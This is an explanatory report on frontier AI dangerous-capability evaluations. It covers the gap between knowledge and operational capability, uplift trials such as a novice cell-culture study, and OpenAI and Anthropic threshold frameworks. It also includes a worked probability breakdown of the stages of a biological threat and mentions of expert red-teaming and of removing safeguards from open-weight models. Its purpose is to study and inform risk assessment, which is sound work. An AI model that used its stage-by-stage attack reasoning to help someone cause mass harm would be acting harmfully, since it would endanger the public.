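# What a model's knowledge shows about its dangerous capability: evaluations for CBRN, cyber and AI research risk

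## What knowledge prerequisites and operational capability mean

Before releasing their most capable models, AI developers test whether these models could help someone cause mass harm. The tests focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, and AI research. AI research is included because a model that can do the work of AI researchers could speed up the arrival of more dangerous models.

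At the larger companies, a safety framework governs what happens with evaluation results. This is a developer's published policy that ties safeguards to the capabilities of its models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Most such commitments are voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to write some of them into law. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all define capability thresholds. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a framework requires stronger safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or filters on its answers. Because developers can't measure an ability directly, they may also set an indicative threshold, which is a test score chosen in advance as a sign that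 the model may have reached the capability threshold.

Developers test models before release because they have the most options then, including adding filters, restricting access and withholding the model. They lose these options once they release an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because users can run it offline and remove its safeguards. In 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers released models with extra protections because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons, though the tests had not shown that they would. Much of the testing behind such decisions measures what a model knows, meaning only that it answers correctly when asked, but harm depends on what someone manages to do. Anyone judging the results therefore first has to work out what a model's knowledge implies about real-world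 risk.

### Keeping cells alive

Growing human cells is a harmless task that shows the difference between knowing and doing. To keep the cells growing in a dish for weeks, a biologist must supply a nutrient liquid, hold them at body temperature and protect them from bacteria and mould. Every few days, when the cells have crowded the dish, the biologist must also loosen them with an enzyme and move a portion to a fresh dish, a step called a passage. A textbook or a language model can explain all of this.

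Suppose the person who has read the explanation must keep a culture alive for three weeks. She has to open bottles without letting spores in, judge through a microscope whether the cells look healthy, and notice problems in time to save them. One careless movement can ruin days of work. She lacks tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn by practice or from others and find hard to put into words. She also needs equipment, materials and patience, which are not knowledge.

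The facts about nutrients, warmth and cleanliness are knowledge prerequisites. A person or model must know them to succeed at the task, but knowing them is not enough. Operational capability is the ability to carry a task through to its result under real conditions. For the cell culture, the result is a dish of living cells at the end of the three weeks. For the tasks that concern safety frameworks, it is a harmful result, and real conditions include everything an exercise may leave out, such as obtaining materials or avoiding detection.

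Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave almost exactly this task to 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Participants had eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and unlimited attempts to thaw frozen human cells and bring them through three passages, with at least 85% of the cells alive at the second and third. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or both the internet and AI models. With AI models, 53 of 77 people succeeded (68.8%), compared with 42 of 76 (55.3%) with the internet alone.

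Some of those who failed had dropped out, so the participants who came to nearly every session provide better evidence. Of the 64 in the AI group, 13 never got a culture through three passages, even though they had eight weeks to try and could get an explanation at any time. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells may be easier to teach by demonstration than by text.

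### Necessary and sufficient conditions

A condition is necessary for a result if the result cannot come about without it, and sufficient if it brings the result about on its own. Fuel, for example, is necessary for driving a petrol car but not sufficient. Knowledge prerequisites are necessary conditions for completing a task. Someone who lacks one cannot complete the task, but someone who has it may still fail for lack of something else the task requires.

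Evaluators make a rule-out when they conclude that a model lacks a capability because it failed at something the capability requires, and a rule-in when they conclude that a model has a capability because it passed a test. A test of knowledge alone supports a rule-out far better than a rule-in, which is the main reason to test knowledge first. Evaluators can use a quick and cheap test to rule out the capability in weak models, then give strong models harder tests.

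Even the rule-out has limits. A model that lacks prerequisite knowledge cannot supply it, but a person may find it elsewhere and still complete the task. The 42 people in the internet group who kept their cells alive did so without any AI model, because what they needed to know was already online. A model may also fail a test because the testers put too little work into elicitation, meaning getting its best performance through prompts, tools or further training. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that outside groups drew more cyber capability out of some models than tests before release had found, by building better tools around them.

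A little arithmetic shows how much knowledge can matter without being sufficient. If a task is impossible without certain knowledge, then

P(success) = P(having the knowledge) × P(success, given the knowledge).

Suppose half of a group of novices have the required knowledge, and one in ten of those who have it can complete the task. The group's success rate is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. A model that gives everyone the knowledge doubles the rate to 10%, provided the newly informed are as able as the rest. That increase is serious when each success could be a catastrophe. But further gains in knowledge can't raise the rate above 10%, because the remaining failures have other causes.

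By the same reasoning, the probability of completing a task with many stages is a product of many probabilities, so it can never exceed the smallest of them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies this to biological weapons and finds that models already help a great deal with gathering information, but that their effect on the whole chain is low and uncertain because physical work and tacit knowledge still limit other stages. That estimate would change quickly if a model began to help with the most limiting stage.

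### Four kinds of evidence

The four kinds of evidence about a model's dangerous capability are knowledge tests, task tests, uplift trials and real incidents, ordered here from furthest from actual harm to closest.

A knowledge test is a set of questions with known answers, used to measure what a model knows or can work out. For the cell culture, the questions might be what the enzyme does or why a dish has turned cloudy. Such tests can also cover some practical knowledge. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes multiple-choice questions on biological threats whose answers are obscure to anyone who has not worked in the field or tried the procedure. Every model OpenAI tested scored above 63%, the 80th percentile for experts with doctorates, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus. These questions can only cover the part of tacit knowledge that someone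 has put into words. A knowledge test also becomes less useful once it reaches saturation, when models score too high for it to distinguish between them.

In a task test, the model must produce a working result, such as an exploit (code that takes advantage of a security flaw) or a newly trained AI model. How close such a test comes to real harm depends on the field. An exploit runs on a computer whether the attack is real or staged, so a cyber test can come close to the real task. In biology, a model working alone can write the instructions for a cell culture or analyse a DNA sequence, but a person or a laboratory robot has to handle the cells.

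An uplift trial, such as the one with the cell cultures, compares people who have a model with people who do not. Uplift is how much better people do with a model than with the tools they would otherwise have. Because researchers observe participants at work, they can see whether participants ask the right questions, believe wrong answers, or give up, which no test of the model alone can show.

Developers also use expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists it as one of three main methods for evaluating misuse, along with automated assessments and uplift trials. Red-teaming can give evidence about a model's knowledge or its performance on tasks, depending on what the specialists request. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, object that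 these exercises usually stop once the model produces harmful content, without testing whether a user could act on it.

Real incidents are the evidence closest to harm, but not necessarily the clearest. There are many in cyber, where Bengio and colleagues describe AI companies' reports that criminals and state-linked groups use their models in operations. But a rise in recorded attacks may come from AI assistance or only from better detection. Fewer incidents are documented outside cyber. The New Republic's *How AI Chatbots Are Supercharging Digital Radicalization* cites a research network that has documented at least five cases, in Singapore, Israel, Finland and two American states, in which lone extremists consulted chatbots in the run-up to attacks. This does not show whether the chatbot made a difference in any of them. The Romanian news agency Mediafax, relaying a Wall Street Journal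 investigation, reported that users had asked several companies' chatbots about biological weapons, and that it was unclear whether they wanted to build one or were testing the chatbot.

The biosecurity group SecureBio ranks evidence in a similar order in *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*. The group expects that even after an attack, it would be very hard to tell whether the attack would have happened without AI. Incidents also come too late to guide a decision about releasing a model.

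### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift is a comparison, so a figure for it means little without knowing what the comparison group had. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the group without AI could use search engines, online textbooks, videos and scientific databases, and could read discussion forums but not post. The organisers blocked every AI tool they knew of, including the AI summaries in search results, and blocked email and chat so that nobody could ask a friend. The other group had the same resources plus the leading models of mid-2025, without the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests. The trial therefore measured what those models added to the open internet. The same models would probably have looked more useful if the comparison group had no internet, and less useful if it had the previous year's models.

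Vaccaro and colleagues propose to express uplift as a ratio,

U = (performance of people with AI) ÷ (performance of people alone),

so that a value of 1 means no gain. For the cell cultures U is 68.8 ÷ 55.3, or about 1.25. By the usual statistical standard the result falls just short of significance, so chance could still account for a gain of that size. If people alone always fail and people with AI sometimes succeed, the ratio is infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a flag for a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. The flag needs care in small trials. One success among twenty people with AI and none among twenty without gives an infinite ratio on the strength of a single person. Ratios also hide how common success is: a rise from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 gives a U of 5, and a rise from 50% to 100% gives a U of 2.

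What the participants have to produce matters just as much, because a trial can find large uplift while measuring only knowledge. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on biosecurity tasks done entirely at a computer. In some trials, participants write a plan, which specialists grade. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) uses such graded plans and warns that a result above its threshold does not mean that anyone could have carried out the plan.

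*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "real uplift" for a gain in practical skill that lets an untrained person competently perform a complex technical task. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), studies of human performance use "uplift" for any measurable gain in performance or output that comes from access to AI, so outside safety research the word does not imply danger.

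### Novices and experts

The same answer from a model can be very useful to one person and useless to another. Hong and colleagues defined a novice as someone with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. An expert has the training to do the work and to recognize wrong advice. In another part of the trial, participants had to choose materials for assembling pieces of DNA, and the models often gave them incorrect sequences and reagents, errors an expert might have caught. Participants with AI first requested materials sooner than those without it, but they requested the correct materials at about the same rate.

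How much a model's knowledge adds to the danger depends on who uses the model. Facts that are not enough for a novice may be all that a trained biologist lacks when she moves into an unfamiliar specialty, since she already has practical skills and access to a laboratory. A model that supplies those facts could enable her to do a task she otherwise couldn't. A specialist in that field would gain little, because she already knows the facts.

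Bengio and colleagues describe an ongoing debate over whether dangerous AI capabilities mainly make skilled people more efficient or enable novices to make a weapon. SecureBio guesses that the first offenders will be people who could almost have made one without AI. The cell-culture trial cannot settle the question because it included no one who already had the skills.

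## What the frameworks' thresholds require and where knowledge tests enter

Developers have to decide which users to worry about when they write a capability threshold. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the lower threshold for biology and chemistry concerns novices. A model reaches it if it gives them "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. Assistance is counterfactual if they would not otherwise have had it, and the baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

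This threshold specifies a user (a novice), an outcome (a known threat), a baseline (the tools of 2021) and a degree of help ("meaningful"), but it doesn't include a test. OpenAI could hardly test for this directly by giving novices the model and seeing whether they made a weapon, so it starts with a proxy, something measurable that stands in for an outcome nobody can safely measure. In biology, much of the proxy consists of questions about what a weapon-maker would need to know.

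A reader can compare any test result with the threshold part by part. The cell-culture trial by Hong and colleagues studied real users, and its comparison group, which had the internet without AI, comes close to the 2021 baseline. But its outcome was a dish of healthy cells, which is far less than a weapon. Its novices also had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, whereas OpenAI counts anyone with a basic relevant technical background as a novice, so the threshold covers some people with more skill than the participants. The multiple-choice questions in OpenAI's gpt-oss model card match even less of the threshold, since they involve no user and the outcome is a correct answer.

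"Meaningful" is the hardest part to check because OpenAI attaches no number to it. People who accept the success rates from the cell-culture trial can still disagree about whether a gain of that size would be meaningful for a weapon.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI sets two levels in each of three domains: biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement, its term for a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model at the High level significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before deploying it. A model at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place even during development. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

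In biology and chemistry, the High level concerns novices and known threats. A model is Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human help once connected to laboratory tools and equipment. The debate over whether AI mainly helps novices or experts therefore affects which threshold evidence is relevant to, and a trial with novices has little bearing on the Critical level.

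The cyber thresholds describe what the model itself can do. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws. It is Critical if, without human intervention, it can produce working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that the software's makers don't yet know about) of every severity in many well-defended critical systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a broad goal. These scenarios don't depend on a novice learning anything, so testers can measure something much closer to the outcome by giving the model a computer system to attack.

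For AI self-improvement, OpenAI classes a model as High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. A model is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. The leading indicator of this is an AI agent that does research at a superhuman level. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster pace, which implies about 20 weeks per generation in 2024.

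Both baseline years are fixed, so a large gain still shows up even if it came in small steps. Suppose each of five successive models raises novices' success rate by 20% over the model before. No single increase looks alarming, but users of the fifth model succeed about two and a half times as often as people with no model (1.2⁵ ≈ 2.49). However, a past year gets harder to reproduce over time. Researchers can't give participants the internet of 2021, so the closest substitute is today's internet with the AI tools blocked.

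If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own safeguard requirements, though the capability threshold stays the same. It must first confirm that the other developer has done this and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

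OpenAI sets no threshold for some dangers because it cannot test for them well enough. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the capability meets five criteria, drawn partly from Meta's framework. One criterion is that evaluations can measure something closely related to the harm. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list of research topics. It explained that much of the knowledge needed for a working nuclear weapon is classified, so nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting.

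### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the early versions paired capability levels with required protections. Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place in time. The May 2025 version allowed Anthropic to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, so evidence that a model fell just short of them was not enough.

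Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as version 3.0 in February 2026 and has since amended it several times, reaching version 3.4 on July 8. Under the rewrite, the company publishes Risk Reports that quantify the risk across all its deployed models (Anthropic, 2026, change log).

The log also records changes in the users and outcomes Anthropic chose. In March 2025 Anthropic added a CBRN threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons, a far more capable user than OpenAI's novice. It also split its AI research threshold in two that month, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically accelerating progress. In May 2026 it revised CB-2, the current policy's threshold for producing novel chemical and biological weapons, to more closely match the threat it was worried about.

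The AI research threshold in version 3.0 concerned compressing two years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 rate, into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it meant the first. Researchers who write code twice as fast may still have to wait for computing power and long experiments, so the rate of progress could rise much less than their productivity. A survey of how much time staff save would measure only productivity.

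A threshold of this kind describes a company's research as a whole, so testing one model cannot settle whether the company has reached it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic declared in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published its assessment of its newest released model, which it did not think had met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

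The table lists these outcomes alongside the evidence the companies use first. "Automated tests" are those that OpenAI runs on every model the framework covers.

| Framework, domain and level | Outcome | Assumed user | First test or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Creating known biological or chemical threats | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | Automated tests of information and troubleshooting |
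| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Developing a highly dangerous new threat, or making a biological threat from start to finish | An expert in the first case, nobody in the second | Automated tests, mainly in biology |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Automating whole attacks, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | None specified | Automated tests, including practice hacking challenges |
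| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Zero-day exploits in many well-defended systems, or new kinds of attack from start to finish | Nobody, or someone who only sets the goal | Automated tests, including practice hacking challenges |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | The benefit of a strong engineering assistant for every researcher | OpenAI's own researchers | Automated tests, with no example in the framework |
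| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, Critical | Fully automated AI research | Nobody | Automated tests, with no example in the framework |
| Anthropic, AI research | Doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve | None specified | Overall rate of progress and expected future models, in the November 2026 decision |

### From a score to a judgement

Before deployment, OpenAI runs scalable evaluations on every covered model. These are automated tests that measure proxies for a capability threshold, and each test has an indicative threshold. In biology, the tests cover five stages of creating a threat, from the first idea to release, and include questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. OpenAI also tests whether the model can use relevant tools, for example to order materials online.

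Staff compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. The group may conclude that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a deep dive, which may include expert red-teaming, tests by outside organisations or laboratory studies. The group weighs all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, and sends its recommendations to OpenAI's leadership, which can reject them. A committee of the board oversees these decisions.

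The tests should show what a determined attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using the most capable settings and the best available supporting software. If it plans to release the model's parameters, it may also train the model further, as an attacker could. It treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better way to draw out the model's abilities.

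OpenAI wants evaluations with high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of flagged models that have the capability, and recall is the share of models with the capability that the test flags. Both depend on where a developer sets the indicative threshold. Suppose that 2 of 20 models have a dangerous capability. With a low threshold, the test flags 8 models, including both dangerous ones, so recall is 100% and precision is 25%. With a higher threshold, it flags only 2 models, one of them dangerous. Precision rises to 50%, but recall falls to 50% because the test misses the other dangerous model. The lower threshold makes more sense for an early gate, because a deep dive can clear the six harmless models that were flagged, while a dangerous model that the test misses may not be examined again.

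In cyber, a score can prompt precautions before a developer decides whether a model has reached a threshold. In capture-the-flag challenges, a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that scores on these challenges rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max three months later. OpenAI expected the trend to continue and began to plan as though each new model could reach the High level. The challenges are task tests, so even this early check measures more than knowledge.

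None of OpenAI's capability thresholds is a benchmark score. Anthropic's first policy came closer, since it measured a model's autonomy against tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed common limits on very capable AI and discussed a more general measure. According to the Ukrainian news outlet RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI regards perplexity as the nearest thing to an IQ score for a model. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A value of 10 means that the model is on average as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones. OpenAI would combine perplexity with other tests, and the company acknowledged that measures of intelligence do not guarantee that people can control a model. This is a proposal and not part of any OpenAI threshold in force.

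OpenAI is also revising the Preparedness Framework. On August 7, 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its model Astra. Eleven days later, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it promised to extend the framework to better cover training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described this as rewriting a document that mostly dates from 2023. OpenAI was still using the existing threshold on September 1, when it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model was Critical in cyber. It does not appear to have published a replacement by the end of November, so the April 2025 wording is still the one to read.

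### What the law adds

OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May 2026 to meet California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Under the Code, the document serves as a public summary of how OpenAI assesses and reduces what the Act calls systemic risks. It covers CBRN, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

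For biology and chemistry, OpenAI carried over the wording of High and Critical, including the sentence about novices and known threats, almost unchanged as Tier 2 and Tier 3 in a later document. But it set a much lower threshold for harm. The risks covered include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or losses, from a single incident.

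In this framework, OpenAI also commits to evaluations that reflect the state of the art and to checking them against further evidence from experts and outside testers. It must write down why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that reasoning. Outside readers can then check whether those conditions have arisen. For example, if OpenAI accepts a risk because novices still fail at laboratory work, a later trial in which they succeed should reopen the decision.

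OpenAI is more explicit about the limits of testing here than in the Preparedness Framework. It states that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that the model has reached it.

### Why knowledge comes first

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it relied on automated tests because it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and evaluations had to keep up. Once experts have written a set of questions, a developer can put them to every new model with little extra work. By comparison, the cell-culture trial took eight weeks, and by the time its results came out in 2026, developers had already released newer models than the ones it tested.

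Automated tests are also easy to repeat under the same conditions. If one model answers 50% of the questions correctly and its successor answers 70%, the developer can attribute the difference to the models, as long as it prompted both equally well and neither had seen the questions in training. The results of two trials with people may differ because one group happened to be more skilled or persistent.

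Knowledge tests are also safe to run, because a model can answer a question about why a laboratory procedure fails without anyone carrying out the procedure or handling dangerous material. The developer still has to protect the questions and answers, since a good test of dangerous knowledge contains some of that knowledge.

Developers can also run a knowledge test before a model is finished, using any of the copies saved during training, called checkpoints. OpenAI may apply its framework to a checkpoint if it expects severe risks during development, and it starts work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold. Early evidence is essential for the Critical level, which requires safeguards during development.

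Finally, a model's knowledge can be a warning sign before anyone can observe the outcome. Waiting for the outcome is risky, as OpenAI's lagging indicator for AI self-improvement shows. By the time a company has seen several months of fivefold progress, it has already built the models responsible. In biology, the outcome might be an attack. An attack requires knowledge, so growth in a model's knowledge can be an early sign of danger even while other obstacles remain.

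How much warning a test gives is uncertain. Anthropic's first policy had a sixfold scaling buffer, a margin meant to ensure that tests gave warning well before a larger model reached a threshold. In its October 2024 log entry, Anthropic reported that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that its techniques could not predict it with confidence. Some of its tests had also lacked basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. Even a test that is easy to run takes skilled effort if a low score is to be good evidence that a model lacks a capability. Anthropic had also completed one round of tests three days late, and it lengthened the interval between rounds from three months to six so that staff would not rush the work.

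### When the proxy replaces the outcome

The objection to this procedure is that a developer who sets out to learn whether novices could make a weapon may end up treating the model's score on a knowledge test as the answer. OpenAI's examples in the Frontier Governance Framework show how easily this happens. The outcome for Tier 2 is that novices can create known threats, but the examples describe accurate, detailed information that enables successful troubleshooting, is similar to what an expert would give in conversation, and is hard for a non-specialist to find. A model could show nearly all of this in a written test without anyone making anything.

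Measuring a proxy instead of the outcome can cause errors in either direction. A developer may restrict a useful model because it answers well, even though its users would still fail in the laboratory. Or the questions may not cover the help that matters, since a model that scores poorly on obscure facts might still be very good at keeping a discouraged novice working or at spotting a mistake in a photograph of an experiment. The second error is more dangerous because it can end the evaluation early. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the OpenAI Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability and recommend no further action, and then no deep dive follows to reveal the mistake.

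OpenAI addresses this mainly with deep dives, which it uses to check whether the automated tests measure the right things. The group can also order one when scores suggest that a model is near a Critical threshold, and it bases its conclusion on all the evidence. These measures would work best if OpenAI also regularly ran deep dives on low-scoring models, because only those could reveal what the automated tests miss. The framework provides for periodic deep dives but sets no schedule.

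A fixed score may be a poor proxy, but an outsider can check whether a model exceeded it. An outsider will find it much harder to check the judgement of a company's own experts when they weigh evidence against a word like "meaningful". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, argues that the framework is a weak commitment because OpenAI doesn't state how sure it must be that its safeguards work. Anthropic had a similar problem in February 2026, when it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the version of its AI research threshold then in force, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

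## Working out where knowledge is the obstacle in biological, chemical and nuclear threats

A knowledge test gives early warning only if a lack of knowledge is part of what stops people from causing harm. To find out whether it is, analysts divide a threat into stages and ask what would stop a particular person at each one. OpenAI uses five stages for a biological threat: ideation (making a plan), acquisition (obtaining materials), magnification (producing more), formulation (preparing the product for use) and release.

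At any stage the person may lack information, skill, materials, equipment or money, or may be unable to continue without attracting attention. An analyst can separate these obstacles by imagining the stage without one of them. If a novice with complete and correct instructions would still ruin the material, a model that writes better instructions will not get her past that stage. The analyst also has to imagine removing several obstacles at once, because a person who needs both instructions and equipment cannot finish the stage with only one of them.

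Whether knowledge is the obstacle depends on who is attempting the attack. A government laboratory has staff and money and doesn't need to hide from the local police. Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models*, criticise existing test sets for ignoring such differences and for neglecting parts of the chain that are not strictly biological. They broke a bacterial threat down into categories, elements, tasks and finally questions, which gave them 1,010 open-ended prompts. Fifteen specialists, including some who know how terrorists and states run covert operations, then rated one model's answers for accuracy and completeness. They separately rated how likely a user would be to accept each answer, because a user who distrusts a correct answer may gain nothing from it.

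Obstacles also affect one another. *The WMDP Benchmark*, a 2024 paper that introduced a set of questions on hazardous knowledge, responds to the objection that materials and equipment are the real bottleneck by pointing out that some knowledge helps people obtain them. An analyst who identifies materials as the obstacle at a given stage may therefore still have to ask what the person knows. Automation and outsourcing may weaken the physical obstacles over time. Someone who knows of a more dangerous threat could also do more harm if she succeeded, even if her chance of success stayed the same.

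For the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI and the biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote long-form questions on all five stages. The versions of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained not to refuse, and the competing models it tested, all seemed able to put together relevant information for each stage. Whether that helps anyone depends on the stages at which they lacked information.

### Multiplying through the stages

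Real estimates for the stages are scarce. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) found no detailed model or study of how access to information raises the risk across the whole chain. The table uses invented figures to show how the calculation works. Its second column gives a novice's chance of passing each stage once she has passed the one before.

| Stage | Chance of passing, given the stage before | Chance of getting this far |
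|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 0.9 | 90% |
| Acquisition | 0.3 | 27% |
| Magnification | 0.2 | 5.4% |
| Formulation | 0.3 | 1.62% |
| Release | 0.5 | 0.81% |

Her chance of completing all five is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0081, or 0.81%.

A model that made her planning perfect would raise her chance of passing the ideation stage from 0.9 to 1 and the total from 0.81% to 0.9%, a factor of only 1.11. Its effect could be no larger even if it answered every question about ideation correctly. A model that doubled her chance at magnification, from 0.2 to 0.4, would double the total to 1.62%. Doubling her chance at acquisition would have the same effect, so the hardest stage differs only in having the most room for improvement. Help with a single stage can multiply the total by at most 1 divided by the present chance of passing that stage, which is 1.11 for ideation and 5 for magnification.

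Modest help at many stages can matter as much as a breakthrough at one. If a model makes ideation certain and multiplies each of the other four figures by 1.4, the overall probability rises by a factor of 1.4⁴ ÷ 0.9, or about 4.3, to roughly 3.5%. Removing the obstacle at magnification altogether would raise it only slightly more. So an evaluator who finds that a model isn't decisive at any stage can't conclude that its overall effect is small. Gains of this size are also hard to detect individually. The cell-culture trial had 153 participants, which was too few to rule out chance for a somewhat smaller gain.

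The multiplication is exact as long as each figure is conditional on passing the stage before. In practice, researchers often measure stages separately and with different people, which can make the product far too low. Suppose that a tenth of a group are skilled and have an 80% chance of passing each of two stages, while everyone else has a 10% chance. In a trial of either stage, 17% of the whole group would pass, and 0.17 × 0.17 gives about 2.9% for both. The true figure is 7.3%, because nearly half of the people who pass the first stage are skilled, which makes those who pass much more likely than the group as a whole to pass the second.

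A single figure for each stage also leaves out repeated attempts. Someone who has a 20% chance each time and can try five times has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8⁵), if the attempts are independent. They might also skip a stage because someone else has already done the work. Errors in the estimates multiply too. If an analyst's figures for the last four stages are each half what they should be, the overall probability is sixteen times too low.

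*ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, applies the same idea to test design. It recommends tasks that each match one step on a pathway to harm, so that the scores together can indicate whether a model could complete the whole pathway. But these scores measure how often the model succeeds on its own, and a person working with the model would have a different success rate.

The number of people who might try matters as well. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a world with many weak actors and a few powerful ones. They found that the perpetrator of an attack would probably be powerful, but that weak actors quickly became the more likely source as the number of necessary steps fell. A simpler calculation gives the same result. If one strong actor has a 90% chance of success at each step and 1,000 weak actors each have a 20% chance, the expected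 number of successes with five steps is 0.59 for the strong actor and 0.32 for the weak actors combined. With four steps, it is 0.66 for the strong actor and 1.6 for the weak actors. A model that did one step for everyone could therefore change which attackers a developer should worry about most.

### Written knowledge, bodily skill and teams

To judge how far a model could raise any of these figures, an analyst needs to know what kind of knowledge each stage requires. Anyone can copy and send the written knowledge in protocols, designs and scientific papers. Tacit knowledge is harder to pass on. Michael Polanyi, the chemist and philosopher who introduced the idea, summed it up as "we can know more than we can tell". In the CIA's *Studies in Intelligence* (2013), Kathleen Vogel, a scholar of science and technology, writes that people acquire it either through trial and error or by learning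 from example, as an apprentice does.

Some tacit knowledge is physical skill, such as a steady hand or a feel for when a mixture is ready. Other kinds are easier to put at least partly into words, such as an experienced worker's sense of why an experiment has failed. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose AI can already provide some kinds of tacit knowledge. A model cannot practise for its user, but it might shorten the practice by spotting mistakes.

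Teams hold knowledge too. In a large project, each specialist knows only part of the work. Vogel notes that some scholars treat a team's knowledge as the sum of what its members know, while others think that people who work together for a long time produce new knowledge that nobody can divide into individual shares. If the first view is right, one model that knows what every specialist knows could replace much of a team. If the second is right, a lone user with that model would still lack something that the team had learned together.

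### The case that tacit knowledge has limited weapons programmes

Much of the argument about tacit knowledge began with nuclear weapons. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that weapon design relies so heavily on designers' judgement that nuclear weapons could in a sense be "uninvented" if nobody passed that judgement on. The historian of science Michael Aaron Dennis draws on their work in the same issue of the CIA journal. He writes that American laboratories needed about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer, and that the United States had only 50 such designers even at the height of the Cold War.

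Dennis's examples show that groups with written plans still struggled. In 1952 the United States decided to set up a second weapons laboratory, at Livermore. Its designers had access to all the written knowledge of Los Alamos, the first, but their first two tests failed. The Soviet Union obtained the plans for an American bomb through espionage and still needed four years to build one, slightly longer than the original project took.

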